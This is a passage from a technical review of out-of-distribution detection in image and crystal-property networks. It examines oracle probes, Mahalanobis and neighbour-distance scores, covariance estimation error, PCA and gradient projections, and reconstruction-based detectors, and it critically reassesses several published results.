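Researchers can estimate this loss by training a classifier, called an oracle or a supervised probe, to tell the latent vectors of ID images from those of OOD images. They pass labelled images of both kinds through a trained network whose weights stay fixed, train the probe on some of the resulting latent vectors, and measure its AUROC on the rest. The probe is useless as a detector because it needs examples of Q in advance, but it helps to locate the cause of a detector's errors.

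Suppose the neighbour distance has an AUROC of 0.60 on some OOD dataset and an oracle reaches 0.95. The latent vectors of in-distribution and OOD inputs differ clearly, but the neighbour distance fails to use the difference. If the oracle also reaches only 0.60, the encoder may have discarded the difference, but the oracle may also be too simple or have too few examples.

Apart from sampling error, the oracle's AUROC is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling from the fourth section, the best AUROC that any function of z can reach. The bound can be loose. In the encoder z = x_y + 0.001x_d from the third section, suppose x_d is 0 for ID images and 1 for OOD images, and x_y numbers ten equally common classes from 0 to 9. A linear oracle can only rank images by the size of z, which gives an AUROC of 0.55, while a classifier that uses the third decimal place of z makes no errors.

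An oracle's score can also be misleadingly high, because the oracle learns whatever separates the two collections of images, including differences in cropping or compression that are unrelated to unfamiliar content.

### Four networks trained on ImageNet

Li and colleagues trained linear oracles on the latent vectors of four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two vision transformers (ViTs), ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000), Textures (surfaces and patterns), and iNaturalist (wild species).

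On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate ID from OOD vectors cleanly. To find out how much this contributed to the errors of an ordinary detector, Li and colleagues split the error of the Mahalanobis distance into three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{Mah}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{chosen}})}_{\text{other}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{chosen}}-A_{\text{Mah}})}_{\text{irrelevant}}.$$

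Each A is an AUROC. A_chosen is the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components of the ID and OOD vectors combined, whichever number gives the highest AUROC. For example, if the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.70, the distance on the chosen components 0.82 and the oracle 0.88, the total error of 0.30 would consist of 0.12 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.06 from other causes.

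Choosing the components this way raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The latent vectors of these networks therefore contained much more information about the OOD images than the plain Mahalanobis distance used.

The gain requires the OOD images, and it did not carry over from one dataset to another. With ViT-S/16, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Two published scores are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ID images. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, and ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of z outside the main ID directions. On the vision transformers, neither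 score was noticeably better than the plain distance at detecting ImageNet-OOD, and in some cases they were worse.

Training on some OOD images has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about a set of OOD images. It improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or restyled pictures of the familiar classes.

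Scores computed from the logits have a different problem, because they measure uncertainty about the class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's prediction may be uncertain even though the photograph is ID. The logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks labelled the striped pictures in Textures as confidently as ID images, and the logit scores performed at about chance. Adding the softmax score to the Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

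### Is the remaining error irreducible?

The oracle used by Li and colleagues is linear, so its AUROC is a lower bound on the best AUROC any detector could reach from z, and its error is an upper bound on the error the encoder makes unavoidable. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the oracle's error irreducible and state that no feature-based method can detect the OOD inputs behind it. The Mahalanobis distance is a non-linear function of z and could in principle beat a linear oracle, which would make the middle term in their formula negative.

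Their simplest example is also inconclusive. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The encoder may plausibly have discarded the difference, since its task did not reward telling cats from dogs. But the plot omits 510 of the 512 dimensions, and the AUROC comes from a single distance score. An oracle trained on the dogs' latent vectors could have shown whether the difference was gone.

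A high oracle AUROC does not rule out rare collisions, because it is an average over a particular dataset. Liang and colleagues found OOD images whose latent vectors nearly match those of ID images, which shows that such collisions exist in trained networks, but not that they are common.

### Larger networks and more data

Larger networks lose less, but the loss shrinks slowly with size. Li and colleagues repeated their measurement on twelve networks of different sizes and training methods. For the largest, a vision transformer called ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC below 0.95). The best of six ordinary scores consistently performed worse than the oracle, and choosing components with access to the OOD images recovered much of the difference.

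Ordinary scores also improved with scale. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the softmax score wrongly accepted 83% of the ImageNet-OOD images on ResNet-18 and 56% on ViT-G/14, the largest network. With the largest logit as the score, these rates were 85% and 45%.

Some of the apparent progress may come from familiarity with the test images. Across 54 networks, the softmax score's AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the training data mattered more. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, although their accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from that collection, so its images were not new to these networks.

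More ID images do not necessarily improve detection if the encoder stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a new last layer on ResNet-18's latent vectors to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Bayesian method, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set and treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign of an unfamiliar input. With more ID images, the range narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of an ordinary network. The extra images reduced uncertainty about which weights best separate the three classes, but not about whether a new image belongs to any of them.

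### Crystals instead of photographs

With photographs, it is hard to know how much of the oracle's error the encoder caused, because nobody knows how well the best possible detector could do with the full images. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied networks for which this is known. The networks predict a physical property of a crystal from its structure, given as a graph of atoms and their neighbours. Fixed rules define the OOD groups, such as crystals that contain oxygen or crystals with cubic symmetry. The full input always determines a crystal's group, so a detector with access to all of it could be perfect.

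The benchmark covers five properties, four network architectures and 15 ways of dividing the crystals. For each division, the larger group served as ID data and the smaller group as OOD data. Yu and colleagues dropped divisions with fewer than 50 crystals in the smaller group, which left 264 combinations, and trained almost every network three times. The latent vectors had between 64 and 256 numbers. For each combination, they compared 15 detectors with a linear oracle and a non-linear oracle, which was a small neural network with two hidden layers. The best detector on average was the cosine score, which measures the angle between a new latent vector and the closest training vector. The table shows average AUROCs.

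| Predicted property | Linear oracle | Non-linear oracle | Cosine score | Mean of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.560 | 0.524 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

(The shear modulus measures how strongly a crystal resists a change of shape, and the bulk modulus how strongly it resists compression. Perovskites are a family of crystals with a common structure, and phonons are vibrations of the crystal.)

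For the first two properties, the oracles did better than the detectors, so Yu and colleagues blame the detectors. They blame the encoders for the other three, where neither did better than chance. The first diagnosis depends on which detector the oracle is compared with. The oracle is 0.08 above the average detector but at most 0.04 above the cosine score, which is less than the 0.05 gap their own criterion requires for the detectors to be clearly at fault.

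The averages of 0.60 also combine very different results. Yu and colleagues shuffled the ID and OOD labels 100 times to estimate the AUROCs that chance could produce. The linear oracle clearly exceeded these in 16 of the 56 combinations for refractive index and 16 of the 60 for shear modulus. If the rest were exactly at chance, these 32 would have an average AUROC of about 0.86. The highest values, often above 0.9, came from dividing crystals by whether they contained oxygen or a halogen, such as chlorine.

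They describe a cluster of combinations in which the oracle reaches 0.7 to 1.0 while the cosine score stays near 0.5 to 0.6. That is probably not true of all 32. If the cosine score had been at most 0.6 in each of them, it would have needed to average about 0.55 in the other 84, where the oracle detected little or nothing, but it exceeded 0.55 in only about 36 of all 264 combinations. So in some of the 32, the cosine score probably detected much of what the oracle did.

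### Did the crystal encoders really discard the information?

The non-linear oracle strengthens the diagnosis for the last three properties. Its AUROC differed from the linear oracle's by only 0.023 on average, and the two had a correlation of 0.971. For these three properties, the non-linear oracle's AUROC never exceeded 0.629. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these results only bound what these two kinds of classifier can extract.

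Sample size is another possible explanation, particularly for phonons. Each combination had only 98 ID and 98 OOD crystals on average. With a fifth held back for testing, each oracle was trained on about 157 latent vectors and could easily miss a subtle difference in a space of up to 256 dimensions. For bulk modulus, each oracle had about 1,100 vectors, so its failure is better evidence of information loss.

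The datasets for the two elastic properties each have 10,987 crystals and use the same 15 divisions, but the linear oracle averaged 0.60 for shear modulus and 0.49 for bulk modulus. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each network has to predict, which is similar to the effect of training labels described in the third section. The bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without recording which elements are present. The shear modulus also depends on the direction of the bonds, so training on it encourages the network to retain more information.

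This explanation fits only part of the evidence. If the shear modulus depends on the arrangement of the bonds, the oracle should detect differences in symmetry well. But divisions that separated the most symmetric crystals were among the hardest for it, and the easiest were divisions by chemical element.

The prediction errors are also puzzling. When the training data contained no halides (crystals with a halogen), the shear networks' errors were about 3.5 to 4 times as large on halides as on familiar crystals, while the bulk networks' errors were slightly smaller on halides for all four architectures. A mistake in assigning crystals to groups could produce the same pattern as the bulk networks', because randomly divided groups would have similar errors and similar latent vectors. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence against such a mistake. They compared the groups' chemical compositions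 directly and found large differences in some cases where the oracle was still at chance. Running the oracle on an untrained network, which has not yet learned to discard information, would be a useful further check.

If the bulk networks' results are correct, their loss of information may be mostly harmless. A detector's failure to recognise halides matters little if the network predicts their properties just as well. More generally, detectors worked better when the network's predictions were less accurate. In the 153 combinations where errors were larger on OOD crystals, the cosine score's AUROC rose by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error ratio, although this trend explained less than half of the variation.

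Predicting phonon frequency is a more worrying case. The error of one architecture, DimeNet++, rose from 40 to 72 on crystals containing a halogen, while the oracles for phonon frequency performed at chance on average. Here the predictions can get worse without the oracle detecting any change in the latent vectors, though the cause is uncertain because the oracle's samples were small.

### The best score depends on the encoder

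Even where z contains the difference, a designer has to choose a score without knowing Q. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on image classifiers trained on four datasets of small images. The classifiers were VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on other images. Their "oracle" is the best of the 22 existing scores in each case, chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't measure how much information z contains.

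For each case, they identified the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the winner. On VGG-13, the energy and the largest logit did best against near-OOD images. As the OOD images became less similar to the training images, geometric scores such as the angle between z and the class means or the distance to the boundary between classes became the best. On the vision transformer, no score consistently won on near-OOD images. On more distant images, the best scores were those that measure how badly the main ID directions reconstruct z.

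The difference matches how close each network was to neural collapse (see the third section). VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13 on a measure of misalignment between the class means and the weights, and the vision transformer scored 0.85 to 1.27. Comparing z with the class means works best when the familiar vectors cluster tightly around those means.

Simple changes to z can also make a score more accurate. On the convolutional networks, projecting z onto the main directions of the training vectors improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. The projection adds no information, so the plain distance must have been using z poorly.

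Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work from eight measurements of neural collapse, without using any OOD images for the new network. They fitted their predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. They measured regret, the difference in error between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. They measured error with AUGRC, which summarises how often a system would accept an input and get it wrong, so lower is better.

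| OOD images | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The paper's main claim is that the shortlist reduces regret by 55% to 80% compared with the fixed score. That comparison favours the shortlist, because its regret depends only on the best of its eight or so scores, which a designer would still have to identify. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction is 36% to 65%. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists did no better than random ones.

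## When does a smaller representation make detection easier?

A longer latent vector can hold more information about an image, but the designer then has to estimate more from the same training images. One way to estimate P is to divide the latent space into cells and count the training images in each. With ten cells per axis, two dimensions give 100 cells, and ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images would put about 12,800 in each on average. Twenty dimensions give 10^20 cells, of which at most one in 78 trillion would contain an image. The learner that accepts everything within a fixed radius of a training image has the same difficulty.

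Real latent vectors occupy fewer cells, but even a 43-dimensional surface would have far too many to count. The Mahalanobis distance avoids counting cells because it needs only class means and a covariance matrix. The matrix's d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries grow with the square of the dimension d, and can still be too many to estimate.

### Estimating a covariance matrix

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) considers latent vectors of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, with about 1,000 to 5,000 training images per class. The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries when the vectors have 2,048 numbers. With 5,000 images, there are about five latent numbers for each entry. With 1,000 images, the matrix has no inverse, because 1,000 vectors vary in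 at most 999 directions around their mean.

When the inverse exists, it can still be badly wrong. Suppose the latent vector has 2,000 independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1, and the designer estimates the covariance from 5,000 vectors. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.14 to 2.7, depending on the direction, although every true variance is 1. The inverse then multiplies squared deviations by about seven in the directions where the training vectors happened to vary least. New ID vectors vary normally in those directions, so they appear to be far away. The average squared distance is exactly d for the n training vectors, but for new ID vectors it is

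$$\frac{(n+1)\,d}{n-d-2}\;\approx\;\frac{d}{1-d/n}.$$

In the example, this is about 3,336 instead of 2,000. A threshold set on the training vectors would flag practically every new ID image. Setting the threshold on separate ID images corrects the false-alarm rate, but the distorted distances also rank images less accurately. If the OOD vectors have the same spread as the ID vectors and a mean shifted by r, the AUROC for large d is approximately

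$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sqrt{d+r^2}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac dn}\right).$$

For r = 8, the AUROC is 0.76 with the exact covariance and 0.71 with the covariance estimated from n = 5,000 training vectors. With the estimated covariance, the AUROC approaches 0.5 as n falls towards d.

The simulations of Maciejewski and colleagues match this formula, although their measure exaggerates the benefit of extra data. They compare OOD and new ID distances with a t statistic, which rose from 39 to 154 when they increased n from 5,000 to 50,000. But the statistic also grows with the number of test vectors, which they increased at the same time. The AUROC rose only from about 0.71 to 0.75. In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 vectors each and one shared covariance matrix, the AUROC was about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a vector with the density around its neighbours,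 kept an AUROC above 0.80.

They also tested a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100, using four versions of the distance. The table shows AUROCs.

| ID and OOD images | Euclidean | Separate variance for each number | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 |
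| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 |

The Euclidean distance, which has no covariance to estimate, was the best of the four in three rows. But estimation error cannot explain the whole table. On CIFAR-10, the shared matrix is estimated from ten times as many images as each class's own matrix, yet it was worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. Sharing a matrix reduces estimation error but introduces another error if the classes have different covariances.

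### How many directions to keep

Keeping only k of the latent directions can reduce the estimation error, but it may also drop some of the difference between ID and OOD images. Suppose the shift of 8 in the earlier example is spread evenly over all 2,000 directions, so any k directions contain the same share of it. The formula then gives the following AUROCs.

| Directions kept | 1,000 training vectors | 2,500 training vectors | 5,000 training vectors | Exact covariance |
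|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | no inverse | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | no inverse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Every extra direction helps when the covariance is known exactly, but when it is estimated from 2,500 training vectors, keeping 1,000 directions is better than keeping all 2,000. Dropping half of the directions lowers the attainable AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69, and estimation error lowers it further, to about 0.65. With all 2,000 directions, estimation error alone lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.62.

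In this example, the AUROC depends on k through k(1 − k/n), which is largest at k = n/2. The best number of directions is therefore half the number of training vectors, or all 2,000 once there are at least 4,000 vectors. This rule holds only when the shift is spread evenly across the directions. If the first few contained most of it, the best k would be smaller.

### Compression inside the network

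A network's layers also reduce the number of directions in which its features vary. Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks*, measured where this happens in two VGG networks and two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They used the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

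$$R=\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

A matrix with singular values 2, 2 and 0.2 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of 2.01, because the third direction adds almost nothing. The stable ranks of the weights and the feature covariance rose through the early layers as the number of channels grew. Both then dropped sharply at nearly the same layer, usually just after the last pooling layer before the final average. From that layer on, the Mahalanobis distance detected all three OOD datasets consistently well.

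According to Kang and colleagues, the later layers respond mainly to the directions in which training images vary. Uematsu and colleagues add that this suppresses most of the differences between OOD images, leaving mainly what those images have in common, which the paper calls dataset bias.

For example, suppose the features before such a layer are (1, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0) for ID images and (0, t, 0.3) for house numbers, where t depends on the digit. If the layer drops the second number, the house numbers all become (0, 0.3). This removes the differences between digits but leaves them all well away from the ID vectors, which become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the features for house numbers were instead (1, t, 0), the same layer would map them all to (1, 0), which is an ID vector.

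The networks' predictions fit this explanation. VGG-13 spread its predictions for new CIFAR-10 images almost evenly over the ten classes, but its predictions for handwritten digits were about as concentrated as if it had used only three of them. Noise added in an early layer also changed the deep features of OOD images more than those of ID images. These are correlations, and no experiment in the paper changed a network's rank while holding everything else fixed.

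Uematsu and colleagues propose a score that projects the latent vector onto the main directions of the last layer's weights and measures the share of its length that remains. A low share suggests that the input is out of distribution. An earlier method, NuSA, kept every direction with a nonzero singular value, while Uematsu and colleagues drop those with a singular value below about 1% of the largest. That leaves about ten directions, one per class. The table shows AUROCs for VGG-13.

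| Score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.886 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Projection, all directions (NuSA) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Projection, main directions | 0.901 | 0.960 | 0.978 |

The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, worked best with about 200 to 400 of the 512 latent dimensions, so it benefited from including many directions in which in-distribution vectors hardly vary.

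The compression was weaker when Uematsu and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There was no clear transition, and detection depended heavily on the layer. Other evidence on whether strong compression helps detection is mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study in which stronger neural collapse improved detection, but Yang and colleagues cite one by Haas and colleagues in which features close to neural collapse made OOD images harder to separate from in-distribution images.

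### Projected gradients

Some detectors start from a much longer vector than z and compress it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the gradient of the energy, which lists how much the energy would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. For ResNet-18, this list has 11.17 million entries per image. The gradient depends on activity in every layer, so the method is not latent-only.

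One method standardises the entries of the gradient and projects it onto its main directions in the training data. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 200 principal components. Principal components would take too long to compute for ImageNet, so it uses the average gradient of each of the 1,000 classes instead. It then computes the usual detection scores from the shorter vector.

With 200 components, a typical ID gradient on CIFAR-10 had only 8% of its length outside the chosen subspace, compared with 87% for house numbers. At 5% false alarms, neighbour distance in the subspace missed 21.6% of OOD images, averaged over four datasets, while neighbour distance on the latent vector missed 27.6%. Ten components were too few and gave a miss rate of 36.1%. Performance improved up to about 230 components, which covered nearly all the variance of the ID gradients, and fell slightly at 250. Wu and colleagues therefore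 recommend using the smallest number of components that covers the ID variance, which can be chosen without OOD images.

They also report that the projection widens the gap between ID and OOD neighbour distances from 0.55 to 1.35, mainly because the distance for new ID images falls from 1.32 to 0.49. These distances are inconsistent with the 8% figure. If ID gradients of length one lie almost entirely in the subspace, projecting them can change the distance between two of them by only about 0.16. The researchers may have scaled the gradients differently when computing these distances, so the distances are weak evidence that projection helps.

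ReAct gave the best result with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It clips unusually large values before computing the energy. The table shows miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| OOD images | ReAct on the latent vector | ReAct on the projected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| SUN (scenes) | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| Places (scenes) | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 45.7% | 26.9% |
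| Average | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Average without Places | 29.8% | 30.7% |

The average gain comes entirely from Places. It is odd that a detector makes no errors on one collection of scenes and misses almost half of another. The gradients may have responded to something other than image content, such as how the files were prepared, but the paper does not test this. With ReAct, the gains on three other networks were about 3 to 10 percentage points, with no perfect scores. Adding the latent and gradient scores together lowered ResNet-50's average to 19.6%.

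The projection did not help every score. With the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, the AUROC fell from 0.64 on the latent vector to 0.49 on the projected gradient. *GradPCA* (2025), a later method that also relies on ID gradients lying in a few class-related directions, reports that the choice of score depends on the encoder. With features from general-purpose pretrained networks, geometry-based scores improve, while confidence-based scores often get worse.

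### Adding dimensions before removing them

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also compress z itself. The designer finds the q directions in which ID vectors vary most, projects a new vector onto them, and measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the vector and its projection. Fang, Tao and colleagues note in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that this error alone is a poor score, and suggest that flat subspaces fit the ID vectors badly.

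Suppose the ID vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin of the plane. They vary equally in both directions, so PCA must keep both, and every point in the plane has a reconstruction error of zero. Now add x² + y² as a third coordinate. It equals 1 for every ID point, so PCA can drop that direction without losing anything about them. At the centre of the circle it equals 0, so the centre has a reconstruction error of 1. The third coordinate adds no information, since it is a function of x and y, but it lets reconstruction error distinguish points off the circle from ID points.

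Fang, Tao and colleagues do something similar with photographs. They scale z to length one and compute M new numbers from it,

$$\phi_i(z)=\sqrt{\frac2M}\,\cos\!\left(\omega_i^\top \frac{z}{\|z\|}+u_i\right),$$

with random directions ωᵢ and random offsets uᵢ. Inner products of these new vectors approximate a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls smoothly with distance. For ResNet-50, the method expands 2,048 latent numbers to 4,096 and then applies PCA. On ImageNet it compares with the neighbour distance as follows.

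| Score | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 54.0% | 15.6 ms | 20 GiB |
| PCA after scaling to length one | 58.4% | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
| Kernel PCA | 48.6% | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |

The detector needs much less storage because it keeps a mean and a set of directions instead of 1.28 million training vectors. The gain in accuracy is smaller. In the same comparison, ReAct alone had a miss rate of 31.4%. Multiplying its score by a factor based on the kernel PCA error lowered this to 17.7%, but using ordinary PCA instead lowered it to 18.7%. The kernel made much more difference with the energy score, where the miss rate was 32.7% with kernel PCA and 49.5% with ordinary PCA. A follow-up with the same main title, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), replaces the random directions with reference points concentrated near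 the boundary of the ID data, and reports better detection with less computation.

### Dividing a fixed number of latent dimensions

The size of the representation can also be part of the encoder's design. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) studies variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a probability distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector. The hierarchical version it uses has three latent layers, and the higher layers are meant to hold more abstract features. The detection score measures how much worse the model fits an image when some latent layers are drawn at random instead of inferred from the image.

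They held the total number b of latent dimensions fixed and made each layer r times the size of the one below. With N layers, layer i then has

$$l_i=b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

dimensions. They tried four ratios: 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| ID images | Best ratio | Layer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.75 | 14, 10, 8 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.5 | 18, 9, 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 170, 43, 11 |

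On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.1 left only two dimensions in the top layer, and images reconstructed from them were unrecognisable. Detection was also worse at a ratio of 0.75 than at 0.25, even though the estimated mutual information between the image and the top layer kept rising with the ratio.

The best ratio is less certain for clothing, because 0.75 was the largest ratio tried. A nearly equal split of 10, 11 and 11 did worse, which suggests that the best ratio is below 1. The experiments also don't show which total size is best, since Williamson and colleagues never varied it for a given dataset. They chose each ratio by its detection scores on the OOD datasets, which a designer without OOD images could not do. But the same ratio was best for nearly every OOD dataset and measure they compared, so a few stand-in datasets might be enough to choose it.

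Their theoretical support is weaker. The proof that a best ratio exists uses the fact that a continuous function has a maximum on a closed interval, but their interval excludes zero. Even with zero included, the maximum could lie at either end. They also cite a bound on estimation error that grows with |Z|, which they interpret as the number of latent dimensions. In the original bound, |Z| is the number of values the latent variable can take. Ten binary dimensions give 1,024 possible values, so the bound grows much faster with dimension than they suggest.

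### Which differences survive

These results are all consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns the best possible detector. Designers have only a few simple scores and a limited number of images, and removing irrelevant variation can make the remaining difference detectable with those scores.

The projection can also remove the difference between ID and OOD vectors. Suppose the entire shift of 8 lies along one of the 2,000 directions. If we keep ten directions, the AUROC is above 0.999 when they include that one and 0.5 when they don't. A random choice of ten has a 1 in 200 chance of including it. Choosing the directions in which ID vectors vary most doesn't ensure that it is included, because OOD images may differ in any direction. Using the OOD images to select components avoids this problem, but experiments by Li and colleagues showed that those components may fail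 on the next OOD dataset.

A detector can guard against this by measuring the length of the part of the vector it drops, as PCA reconstruction errors do. In the example, the length of the other 1,990 numbers gives an AUROC of only 0.76, because ordinary variation hides most of the shift. The method works much better when ID vectors lie almost entirely within the kept directions, as with the gradients on CIFAR-10. But reconstruction error doesn't measure differences inside the kept subspace, so the detector needs a second score for those, as in D-KNN.

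A designer who has projected away a useful direction can go back to the full latent vector and choose another projection. If the encoder itself has removed the direction, only the image or an earlier layer can still contain it.

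## Do detectors that go back to the image do better?

A detector that uses the image as well as the latent vector can distinguish two images with the same latent vector, so the ceiling from the fourth section does not apply to it. But the image also contains the detail that the encoder usefully discarded, such as the positions of blades of grass, and this variation can hide the difference between ID and OOD images. Whether such a detector does better depends on how it uses the extra information.

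### Decoding the latent vector

A reconstruction detector adds a decoder g, which the designer trains on ID images to rebuild x from z. The score is the reconstruction error:

$$d(x)=\|x-g(f(x))\|.$$

If x and x′ have the same latent vector, the decoder turns both into the same picture, so by the triangle inequality their reconstruction errors add up to at least ‖x − x′‖. If the decoder rebuilds the ID image almost perfectly, the error for the OOD image is therefore close to the distance between the two images.

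The three-number pixels from the fourth section show the effect. The encoder computes (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃), ID pixels have x₃ = 0.5, and the OOD pixels have x₃ = 0.6 but the same latent distribution. The decoder g(z) = (z₁ − 0.5, z₂ − 0.5, 0.5) rebuilds every ID pixel exactly. The OOD pixel (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) has the latent vector (0.9, 1.0), which decodes to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Each value is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error, measured as Euclidean distance, is about 0.17. This error separates OOD pixels from ID pixels perfectly, although every latent-only detector has an AUROC of 0.5.

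The argument covers only OOD images that collide with well-reconstructed ID images. The pixel (0.95, 0.5, 0.5) is brighter than any ID pixel, but this decoder reconstructs it with zero error. Its latent vector (1.45, 1.0) is outside the ID range of 0.6 to 1.4, so a latent distance would detect it. Reconstruction error and latent distance therefore miss different OOD images, and a detector needs both. Trained decoders behave similarly when they interpolate between training examples, as Batson and colleagues found for particle collisions.

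Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how well a decoder has reconstructed an image. Suppose an image consists of alternating black (0) and white (1) stripes, each one pixel wide. A reconstruction with the stripes shifted by one pixel looks almost identical, but every pixel is wrong by 1. A uniform grey reconstruction is wrong by only 0.5 everywhere. A finely textured ID photograph can therefore have a larger error than a smooth OOD picture.

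### Reading several layers or several encoders

A detector can read layers that may still contain the lost difference, instead of decoding z. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tests this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network averages each feature map from an early stage (128 numbers) and the last stage (512 numbers), and a small layer compresses these 640 numbers to 512. The detector scales this vector to length one and computes its Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combines the distance with the similarity to the nearest class mean and the uncertainty of the class prediction.

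Ray also tried CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each latent vector towards the centre of its class. The table shows AUROCs from one training run per variant, averaged over house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise.

| Variant | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Both stages, no CenterLoss | 0.948 |
| Both stages, CenterLoss | 0.937 |
| Last stage only, CenterLoss | 0.927 |

CenterLoss slightly raised classification accuracy but made detection worse. Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes for OOD images to stand out, and that they distort the covariance matrix. But the evidence is thin, because the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs with CenterLoss, so two runs of the same variant would typically differ by about as much as these variants do. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing, because the gap is 0.012 and the standard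 deviation is 0.004.

The paper's title also says that "multi-scale Mahalanobis wins", but the winning score is not a Mahalanobis distance alone. The network that combines the three measurements learned from 5,000 house numbers and 2,000 noise images, while rivals such as the neighbour distance saw no OOD images and used a less accurate classifier (87% against 93%). The house numbers may not have helped much, though. With CenterLoss, training the combining network on noise alone gave an AUROC of 0.922 on house numbers, compared with 0.916 when it had seen some. (The paper's text reports a fall to 0.891, but that is the figure for CIFAR-100.)

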